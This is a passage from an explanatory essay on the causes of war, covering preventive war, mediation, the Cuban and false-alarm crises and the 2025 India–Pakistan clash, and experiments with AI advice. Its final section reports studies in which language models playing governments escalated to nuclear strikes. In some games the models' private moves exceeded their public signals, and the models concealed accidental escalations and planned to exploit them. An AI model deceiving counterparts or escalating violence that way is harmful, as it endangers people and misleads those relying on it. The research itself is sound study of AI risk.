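The findings on alliances and arms are harder to interpret. States arm and look for allies when they already expect trouble, so these steps may be signs of danger as well as causes of it. Senese and Vasquez dealt with part of this problem by modelling the start of a dispute and its escalation together. The University of Alabama's *You Don't Need to Analyze International Conflict by Just Confrontation Onsets* points out that such models are limited by their data, which mostly summarise a whole confrontation and its participants. A researcher needs the order of events within a dispute to tell whether a build-up frightened the other side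 or followed its threats.

### How often states strike first

The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in the twentieth century. An essay from the Carnegie Council lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The First World War is a doubtful case, because some German leaders in 1914 also had preventive motives. According to the essay, such wars are rare because a government seldom knows whether its opponent is preparing to attack or to defend itself. Fear of a surprise attack could still make a settlement harder by shrinking the range of possible deals, as Fearon suggested, but very few wars seem to start from that fear alone.

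Preventive wars are harder to count. Lindley estimates that 29 per cent of the 79 interstate wars were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent. He classed a war as pre-emptive or preventive mainly when a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. He could not separate the two because the data do not show how imminent a threat was.

That rule fits badly with the theory. Japan in 1941 both wanted to change the existing order and feared decline, so it could belong in either group. Lindley also found that the attackers in his pre-emptive and preventive wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked. In the standard account, a preventive attacker is usually the stronger state and wants to fight while it still is. His pre-emptive and preventive category may therefore contain many weak states that felt threatened for other reasons.

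In Lindley's data, states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945. He takes a failure to win as a sign of miscalculation. Some of these states may have taken a sensible risk and failed, but that alone would hardly explain such a large fall.

### Testing for fear of decline

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, looked for the preventive motive in two types of pairs of states and estimated whether war was more likely when it was present, a comparison that case histories leave out. The motive was often present when states fought, but it had no consistent effect on the probability of war. This matches the first version of the invented example, where fear of decline is common before wars and equally common before peaceful settlements.

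Lemke may have measured the wrong thing, because leaders act on the power they expect a rival to have, which may differ from what the rival later gets. Bell and Johnson, in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), built a statistical forecast of each state's future power. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rises, other states become more likely to start a war against it. This supports the preventive explanation if leaders' forecasts resembled the statistical one.

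Levy notes that in the mid-1930s France worried most about the German army, while Britain worried about German air power. A single index of national power cannot capture both fears, so he recommends testing military, economic and demographic measures separately. Expectations about how long an advantage will last also matter. Britain thought Germany's advantage would be temporary, and Levy considers this the critical reason for British appeasement.

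The effect may also depend on conditions that an average hides. *Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) uses a formal model to argue that unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous. It also predicts that war is more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debt, even though borrowing for a war then costs more. The paper extends Lemke's study of major powers from 1816 to 1992 and finds evidence for the prediction about interest.

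Some of the most dangerous power shifts may be missing from the data. If the threat of attack deters a state from arming openly, as Debs and Monteiro argue, there is no war or power shift for a researcher to count. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, they add that the better preventive attacks work, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming. A researcher who compared arms programmes with attacks could therefore find almost no connection, even if fear of such programmes had caused every attack.

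States have sometimes feared decline and still held back from war. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the Pentagon, says that preventive war was never seriously considered and that the main reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars. But the United States also had few bombs then, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Europe.

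### Why tough opponents seem to have more wars

Resolve is even harder to measure than expected power. Calling a government irresolute because it backed down only restates the result. A fair test needs a measure from before the crisis, such as the value of the disputed land or the closeness of an alliance, but these are poor guides to what a leader will risk.

States also choose which crises to start. Suppose 100 governments are considering a challenge to a neighbour, and 20 of them are determined while 80 are half-hearted. If the neighbour looks weak, all 100 challenge it, the half-hearted back down when it resists, and 20 wars follow. If it looks strong, only the determined 20 challenge it. If half of them then back down, 10 wars follow. Strength halves the number of wars in this example, but someone who looked only at crises would see a 50 per cent risk of war with strong neighbours and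 20 per cent with weak ones, and might conclude that strength provokes war.

Signorino and Tarar (2006) warn that the usual statistical methods don't account for this kind of anticipation, which is equivalent to leaving out an important variable. They recommend using a statistical model with the same sequence of choices as the theory being tested.

### Mediators and peacekeepers

Mediation raises a similar problem. Suppose a mediator cuts the risk of war from 50 to 40 per cent in hard disputes and from 10 to 5 per cent in easy ones, but mostly takes on the hard ones.

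| Disputes | Without a mediator | With a mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10 wars in 20 disputes | 32 wars in 80 disputes |
| Easy | 8 wars in 80 disputes | 1 war in 20 disputes |
| All | 18 wars in 100 disputes | 33 wars in 100 disputes |

Mediation makes war less likely in both easy and hard disputes. Yet mediated disputes end in war almost twice as often as unmediated ones, because mediators take on more of the hard disputes. If they preferred easy disputes, the same comparison would make mediation look much more effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for signs of difficulty such as earlier wars, but they can't adjust for what a mediator may know from private talks, such as that one side is ready to settle, because no dataset records it.

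In *Agreement without Peace?* (2008), a study of international crises, the political scientist Kyle Beardsley found that mediation makes formal agreements more likely and at first reduces the risk of a new crisis, but that mediated settlements are more fragile in the long run. Outside pressure can make both sides accept terms that they no longer want to keep once the pressure fades. A study that followed each case for only a year or two would miss this fragility.

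The best-known evidence on peacekeepers comes from civil wars. In *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), Virginia Page Fortna found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. Allowing for this, she found that they cut the risk of renewed war by more than half. Peacekeepers between states depend heavily on consent. UN troops had stood between Egypt and Israel for ten years when Egypt told them to leave in May 1967, and the Six-Day War began within three weeks.

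### Cuba, 1962

Individual crises can show what the datasets leave out, such as what leaders knew, what they offered in private and how close they came to a different decision.

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba. His secret recordings show that on the first day he expected at least to bomb the missile sites. He kept the discovery from the public until 22 October, and over those six days he changed his mind and chose a blockade. Soviet records later showed that Cuba held about 40,000 Soviet troops, several times the American estimate. It also held nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, and the Americans did not know the warheads were there. An early attack would have been much more dangerous than Kennedy realised.

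On 27 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly demanded that the United States remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. That evening Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said that the United States could remove the missiles in four or five months but could not say so publicly. In his own memorandum, Robert Kennedy described a looser assurance and denied that it was a bargain. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles, and the Jupiters had left Turkey by the following April.

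American officials denied for years that there had been a deal. Anyone classifying the crisis from the public record would have counted it as a success for threats, when it was at least partly a trade. Other settled crises may have involved similar secret concessions, which would make firmness look more effective than it is.

The concession may not have been decisive. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, historians who worked in Soviet archives, concluded that Khrushchev had already decided to retreat when Dobrynin's report reached him. Former secretary of state Dean Rusk revealed in 1987 that Kennedy had prepared a way for the UN secretary-general to propose a public trade of missiles. Both leaders apparently still had room to compromise, so peace did not depend on the conversation Dobrynin reported.

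The settlement of the Cuban missile crisis depended on both sides getting through 27 October 1962 without a war. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed to bomb the responsible site if this happened, but he held back. Another American plane strayed over Siberia. At sea, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that others, including Vasili Arkhipov, then calmed him down. Some other Soviet submariners doubted this account. The leaders' restraint explains why they looked for a settlement, but luck played a large part in giving them time to reach it.

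### The false warnings of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, without the president aboard. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes judged the warning false. A 1980 Senate report by Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart and a 1981 General Accounting Office report traced the error to test data that had entered the live warning system.

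The routine worked in this case because the stations gave evidence independent of the faulty screens and there was enough time to check with them. Luck mattered less than it had in Cuba, though a simultaneous fault in one of the sensors would have made the decision harder. Declassified papers show that some officials remained worried. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines.

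The Soviet Union had its own false warning on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it shot down a South Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a command centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In later interviews he said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system and that ground radar showed nothing. Investigators blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

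The evidence that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is thin, although he is often credited with it. The story became public in the 1990s through a retired Soviet general's memoirs and Petrov's own interviews. He had no authority to launch missiles. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that the Soviet Union would never have decided to launch on the basis of a single source of data. The mission had reason to defend the old system, but the Soviet command could have waited a few minutes for its radar. Petrov certainly kept a false alarm from reaching his superiors with his endorsement. He was on duty partly by luck, and he thought his colleagues might have reported an attack, because they were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, whereas he had a civilian education.

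No false warning has ever started a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If four false warnings had each carried a 5 per cent chance of starting one, the chance of all four ending safely would still have been about 81 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it would have been about 41 per cent.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it described as terrorist bases, and announced that it had avoided Pakistani military facilities. Pakistan shot down Indian aircraft that night. Both sides then used drones and missiles, and by 10 May each was attacking the other's air bases. They agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon. Uppsala University counts the fighting as one of the eight interstate conflicts of 2025,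 but researchers who define war as at least 1,000 battle deaths would call it a crisis that ended without war.

The governments disagree about what stopped the fighting. India says that Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart and the two agreed terms directly. President Trump announced the ceasefire first and claimed that the United States had mediated it, and Pakistan thanked him. India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, whereas Pakistan welcomes it, so each had reason to give the account it did. The accounts may be compatible. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken to Pakistan's army chief that day, and American pressure could have led to the call, with the officers then agreeing the terms themselves.

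The uncertain military result probably helped end the fighting. India could point to the bases it had hit and Pakistan to the aircraft it had shot down, so both governments could tell their people they had won. In bargaining models, disagreement about strength is usually an obstacle to peace, but here it may have let both leaders stop without appearing to lose.

The records remain closed, so it is hard to say how much luck was involved. One of the bases India struck was close to the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and Pakistani officers had little time to work out what India intended. Trump and General Anil Chauhan, India's most senior officer, each had an interest in the account he gave. Trump said he had prevented a nuclear war, while Chauhan said the two sides had never come near using nuclear weapons.

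The ceasefire left the dispute over Kashmir unsettled. India said it had only paused its operation and would treat any future terrorist attack as an act of war. If it keeps to that policy, the next crisis could begin with strikes on air bases, which in this crisis came only on the last day.

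## Experiments with people, with and without AI advice

Experiments can test possible causes of war on a small scale, which is useful because nobody can rerun July 1914 with a weaker Russia to see whether Germany still goes to war. Experimenters give participants a simplified dispute and change one feature of it for a randomly chosen half. If the difference in behaviour between the two groups is large enough, that feature probably caused it.

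### Bargaining games with shifting power

People who expect to deal with each other for a long time often cooperate better, because cheating invites retaliation. Fearon's model of preventive war predicts the opposite when power is shifting, because a longer future gives the rising side more time to exploit its strength. This prediction is hard to test on real governments, since nobody can observe how far ahead a leader is looking. Researchers have tried indirect measures, such as the time until the next election, but these also reflect many other things.

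In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested the prediction on students in 2009. Each pair played anonymously by computer and had one point to divide in every round. The rising player proposed a division, and the declining player accepted or rejected it. A rejection meant war, and each player lost 0.2 points. The computer then drew a winner, who received the whole point in that round and all later ones. The rising player's chance of winning this draw was 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 afterwards. Both players knew the rules and these probabilities.

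After each round, the computer randomly determined whether the game would continue. The chance of another round was 0.7 in one treatment and 0.3 in the other.

When that chance is 0.7, a game lasts 3.33 rounds on average. The declining player can expect 0.7 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 2.13 points from fighting at once. If he waits until the second round, fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 3.33 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the rising player will offer him no more than that. The second round has only a 0.7 chance of happening, so it is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to him now. Even if he gets the entire first point, accepting is worth 1 + 0.56 = 1.56, which is less than 2.13, so he should reject every offer.

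When the chance of another round is 0.3, fighting at once is worth only 0.8 and the future after a deal is worth about 0.07. The declining player should therefore accept any offer of at least 0.73. The model predicts a war in every game of the first treatment and in none of the second.

Thirty-six people took part in each treatment, in sessions of twelve. Each person played everyone else in their session once, then played them all again. In the second set of games, the declining player rejected the first offer 63 per cent of the time when the future was long and 51 per cent when it was short. The model predicts 100 per cent and zero, so the difference was in the predicted direction but far smaller. If the treatments had made no difference, chance would have produced a gap this large about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for offers of at least half the point, which players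 rejected 61 per cent of the time when the future was long and 45 per cent when it was short.

Rising players may have caused much of the unpredicted fighting by offering too little. When the future was short they should have offered 0.73, but their average offer was 0.56 in the first set of games and 0.63 in the second. On the model's assumptions, a declining player who was offered 0.63 did better by fighting. The rising players may have thought that anything above half was generous. The model is therefore better at describing the declining side's temptation to fight than the rising side's willingness to offer enough to prevent it. Levy thought that case studies of preventive war neglect the question of what the rising state offered.

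The two treatments also differed more with practice, in the second set of games, after each person had faced eleven opponents. A head of government deciding on a preventive war has had no such practice, so the smaller difference in the first set may be the better guide to real decisions.

*Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) used a different model and also found that people became more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important. This makes it less likely that some detail of Tingley's game produced his result. Together, the two experiments provide direct evidence that a longer future can cause fights, which the statistical studies of declining states could not. They also suggest that the common advice to draw rivals into long-term dealings could backfire if one of them is rising fast.

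These experiments do not settle Gartzke's objection that war always requires some uncertainty, because Tingley's players knew the odds and the costs but still had to guess how the other player would behave.

The stakes were also small. A point was worth one dollar, so a declining player who wrongly accepted an offer in the long-future treatment lost as little as 57 cents on average. Tingley described the task to participants without mentioning states or wars. This kept their opinions about real conflicts out of the results, but it also removed fear, national pride and domestic rivals, which might make a leader more or less willing to fight. He saw no clear reason to expect students to behave in the opposite way to leaders, though he cited an experiment by Mintz and colleagues suggesting that different groups look for different information when a task describes a conflict.

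### Advice from an algorithm

People advised by a machine can make two opposite mistakes. Automation bias leads them to accept bad advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject good advice in favour of their own judgement, even when the machine is more reliable. The second mistake can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

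Kahn and her colleagues measured both mistakes among 236 cadets at West Point, the United States Military Academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 as part of a survey of 9,000 adults. The researchers chose respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so that they would resemble the cadets.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds for each. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, and participants were told whether this adviser had been extensively tested or was still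 being tested. The source, the description and whether the advice was right all varied at random.

The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
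| Switched to a wrong answer when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences such as age and sex | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

When the AI was wrong, it misled members of the public about twice as often as it misled cadets. The true gap may be larger, because bad advice can only change a person's answer from right to wrong if they started with the right one, and the cadets probably did so more often, judging by their practice scores.

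The last row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But they counted participants as following advice only if they switched. About half of the advice was right, so a figure of 45 per cent of all rounds means that about nine in ten people who received good advice did not switch. Many of them had presumably already given the right answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer, so it is poor evidence that cadets distrust AI too much.

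The cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the advice. They switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been thoroughly tested as when it was still being tested, but whether it was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Among the public, neither the testing nor the type of adviser made a significant difference. Here the experiment does show cause, because participants were randomly assigned the description they read.

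Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI made the West Point cadets more careful. But the cadets also differed from the public in nationality, sex and scientific education, and they took part three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the statistical analysis neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted whether they followed bad advice. The cadets' training could have protected them, but so could the selection of applicants or a stronger wish to do well on a military task. Giving some cadets the training before the test and others afterwards would help separate these explanations.

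The experiment probably understates the danger from an accurate system. Its AI was wrong about half the time, and an army would soon stop using such a system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a machine that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer whose software has been right for months has less reason to check it, and is more likely to miss its first serious mistake. The experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

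### A replica of a targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes an experiment closer to real military work, in which researchers built a detailed replica of an AI system used to choose military targets and tested it on serving personnel. According to Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part across two experiments. Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, contrary to the common fear that soldiers will trust such systems too readily.

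This reluctance may be reasonable. If the machine recommends a strike that would kill many civilians, an officer may be right to demand better evidence than usual. The same people might be less cautious during a war, with a commander waiting and dozens of other recommendations to review.

The participants became less averse to the AI and considered its recommendations more thoughtfully when it gave reasons for them. Explanations are a promising remedy for excessive distrust, but Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can lead people to trust a machine when they should not, particularly if they know little about AI.

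Both studies mainly tested whether a person would accept a machine's judgement, but in an army that person also has orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the result can be just as bad as with automation bias, even if the officers themselves have none. Allison described this kind of organisational routine, and testing it would require experiments on teams with a chain of command.

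Neither study tested advice on whether to escalate a crisis. A participant judging whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile can look at its wings, but nobody can check in the same way whether mobilising an army will make an opponent concede or attack. *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, reports that some widely used language models chose escalatory responses while others chose to reduce the conflict. To measure the effect of such advice, a researcher could give officers the same crisis and randomly assign each one an adviser that favours either escalation or restraint. The difference between the two groups' choices would show how far the advice moved them, though not which choice was wiser.

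### When the rival's AI is unknown

What each side believes about the other's AI could also affect a crisis. The same think tank, CSIS, had studied this in two crisis games in early 2023, which *Algorithmic Stability* describes. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green, a nuclear-armed state whose small ally, Orange, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups. One group knew how Purple's AI capabilities compared with Green's, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it to make decisions. The players did not know that Purple's moves followed a script, which became more violent whatever they did.

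In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. There was no significant difference between players who knew about Purple's AI and those who did not in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful these were overall. However, players who knew chose the mildest options more often, ten times against four. Those who did not know favoured middling options, which made up 60 per cent of their choices against 36 per cent in the other group. CSIS interprets these middling choices as attempts to probe what Purple could do and how determined it was.

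Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, but they worried that Purple's software might mistake this for preparation to attack. They generally thought direct contact between leaders could reduce that danger.

Purple then fired missiles at Orange's bases, killing up to 20 of Orange's troops and four of Green's military advisers. Players had to choose which part of Purple's military network to attack. Those who knew about its AI tended to target the systems that supported its commanders' decisions, hoping to slow the crisis. Those who did not know tended to target its weapons. Some players also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information. Again, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

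The only significant difference came in the third round, after Purple had struck targets across Orange and Green. Players who knew about Purple's AI responded with limited strikes, partly to leave Purple a way out. Players who did not know about it chose a stronger conventional attack, arguing that this would make up for what they did not know and prevent worse fighting later. The groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought their choices were to lead to nuclear war.

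CSIS argues that these results count against the view that AI makes crises inherently more dangerous, but the games were too small to support this. If 7 of 15 players in one group and 3 of 15 in the other had chosen to attack, the difference would not have been statistically significant on the usual tests, though it would matter a great deal in a real crisis. The one significant result may also be due to chance. CSIS made at least six comparisons between the groups, and if AI had no effect, six independent tests at the 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about 26 per cent of the time. Players also discussed each round with others in their group, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the choices.

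War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* says that wargaming usually relies on small numbers of games with uncontrolled variables, largely because researchers lack the resources to run more. The CSIS games are more useful for their record of players' reasoning. Experienced officials who could not tell how an opponent's AI worked saw hitting harder as a way to reduce their own risk. This suggests that secrecy about military AI could add to the hidden information that already makes bargaining difficult.

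A government might instead announce that part of its response is automatic. Another article in War on the Rocks sets out the case for this in nuclear deterrence, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling. If a machine is certain to retaliate, an enemy gains nothing by testing a leader's nerve, so the threat is more credible than one a leader could withdraw. The machine would solve a commitment problem by carrying out a threat that its owner might later prefer to abandon. But the enemy has to believe that the machine exists and that nobody can switch it off, and a government has the same reason to bluff about this as about its own resolve. A machine that nobody could stop would also be dangerous in a false alarm like that of November 1979, because officers would have no chance to check the warning.

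## International crises played out by language models

Researchers have also studied language models by having them play governments in invented crises. They give each model a country to lead, some aims and a description of the situation. On each turn, the model chooses from a menu of actions, such as opening talks, imposing sanctions or launching an attack. A program works out the results and sends each model an updated account of the crisis. Researchers usually score each action by how violent it is, so they can measure whether the crisis is getting worse.

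*Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in a game that later studies build on. In each run, one model played eight countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had an escalation score, from −2 for a peaceful action, such as starting negotiations, to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) notes that the most escalatory model, GPT-4-Base, was the only one its developer had not trained with human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the highly rated ones.

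Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested how models behave over a long crisis in which each side can build a reputation. He set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

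The two countries, Alpha and Beta, both had nuclear weapons. Alpha had more of them and better technology, while Beta had a much larger army. Their leaders closely resembled Kennedy and Khrushchev.

On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, along with the action the other had taken. A signal therefore could not affect the opponent's choice on the same turn, but it could affect how much the opponent trusted later signals.

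The menu had 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one was to return all forces to where they had been before the crisis. The rest ran from diplomatic protest through conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program gave territory to whichever side had acted more violently, and gave more when the gap was larger. A lead of five points won the game outright.

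| Most violent level reached | All 21 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or above | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or above | 95% | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or above | 76% | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 14% | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model's figures are shares of its 14 appearances, with a game against itself counting as two. Only GPT-5.2's game against itself stayed below the level of a tactical strike. It lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

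Payne describes the second row as tactical nuclear use, and its figure of 95 per cent made headlines. But the row includes everything ranked above a limited strike, and two of those actions are only threats to launch a strategic attack, so the share of games in which a model actually used a nuclear weapon may be lower. A game of 20 turns also counted if it included a single strike. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* points out that even the most aggressive model chose actions at this level at most 11 per cent of the time.

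No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

Nuclear moves seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents chose a milder action on the next turn after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which were signals or threats. For tactical strikes and above, the rate is 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in his appendix. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 6 to 32 per cent. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* applies the 25 per cent figure to tactical strikes, which makes them look more effective than they do in the paper.

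### The effect of deadlines

Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, at which point the side holding more territory won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of a tactical strike in one of its six open-ended appearances and in all eight with a deadline. In a contest for mineral rights, it was behind on the last turn and chose a limited nuclear strike, reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

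If deadlines had made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would have fallen in the deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. This is fairly good evidence that something changed its behaviour. On Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000, its average action rose from 78 without a deadline to 200 with one. The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average rose from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

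The scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes. In one, each side faced a possible nuclear attack within hours and certain destruction if it failed to strike first. In another, the enemy meant to overthrow the government, and "all options must be considered". Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of these scenarios. He still thinks the deadlines caused the change in GPT-5.2's behaviour, because it changed in the same way across several scenarios.

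Payne suggests that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate until defeat looked certain, though he cannot prove this without access to OpenAI's records. A safety test that used only open-ended crises would have rated GPT-5.2 the most cautious of the three models and missed how it behaved when time was short.

### How the models treated accidents

Payne added accidents to represent technical failures and unauthorised actions. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with something one to three steps more violent. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. There were 46 accidents in 18 of the 21 games.

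No model told its opponent that an action had been accidental, although the prompts raised that option. Some models planned to exploit the confusion. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, which Payne compares to the human habit of blaming other people's behaviour on their character. Jervis found a similar habit in governments.

In this game, it was often reasonable to conclude that a move beyond what a model had signalled was deliberate. Claude exceeded its signals in 60 to 70 per cent of its actions at the more violent levels. If 10 out of 100 nuclear-level moves exceeded the signal by accident and 50 did so on purpose, an opponent that saw a move exceed its signal should put the chance that it was deliberate at five in six. Admitting to an accident might not have helped, since a model that had attacked on purpose could make the same claim.

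Accidents also caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into all-out attacks. Gemini deliberately chose the third war, in the scenario where each side risked destruction if it failed to strike first. The LessWrong post objects that accidents could only make an action more violent. Real mishaps can also weaken an action, as when a missile fails to launch or a unit never receives its orders. The post also notes that both accidental wars ended the game immediately, before either side could respond to the mistake.

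### How much the rules produced the result

The scoring rewarded escalation. If one side attacked and the other only protested, the attacker gained territory. Threats to destroy cities counted as ordinary nuclear threats until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so a model had a reason to use one before making such a threat, to get full credit for it. The published rules deducted military forces lost in combat but nothing for dead civilians, so a model that was losing on the last turn risked little by trying a nuclear strike.

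The game also left out what makes most real wars avoidable. Payne describes the contest as zero-sum, where whatever one side gains the other loses. The final score did not count the destruction that gives real states a reason to settle. The models also could not end the game by agreeing to divide the territory. They could propose a ceasefire, but only by stopping their own military activity, which lost them ground if the opponent fought on. Their refusal to make concessions is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a negotiation where both sides could gain.

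Some of the models' reasoning came directly from their instructions. Payne reports that in every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance of power shifted. But the rising power's instructions described this as its moment to challenge the established order, and Claude cited an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. In standard bargaining theory, a rising state should prefer to wait, so the models may have been following their instructions rather than discovering a motive for war.

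Payne anticipated the objection that the Cold War setting had steered the models. He replied that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its style whichever country it played. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another, but the shared rules could still have pushed all three towards violence.

Dustin League and William Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported in War on the Rocks that a game with looser rules had a different result. Their models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, setting their own aims and describing their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The models avoided war, and avoided it again when one side got new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

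League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether their results differed from Payne's because the moves were freely written or because there were no set goals. They propose running a few hundred games with one fixed version of a model and varying these two features separately. Repeating the same game would measure a model's bias more precisely but would not show where it comes from.

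*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) puts more weight on the models' training texts. Strategists have written a lot about threats and resolve but much less about how to stop a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts seldom reach the training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't easily explain League and Dawson's first two games, in which models presumably trained on similar texts found peaceful ways out.

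Panda and Reddie also object to treating such games as a substitute for wargames with people. They think the games provide evidence about language models but very little about how human leaders would handle a nuclear crisis. Payne is more hopeful, arguing that researchers could use models to study human crises once they know where models reason like people. League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie about human leaders, but think the models' behaviour is still worth studying because governments are likely to use models.

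### Changing the instructions

Elbaum and Panter tested whether an ordinary user could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the version of Rivera and colleagues' game that starts without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They ran the game ten times with each of several settings and instructions.

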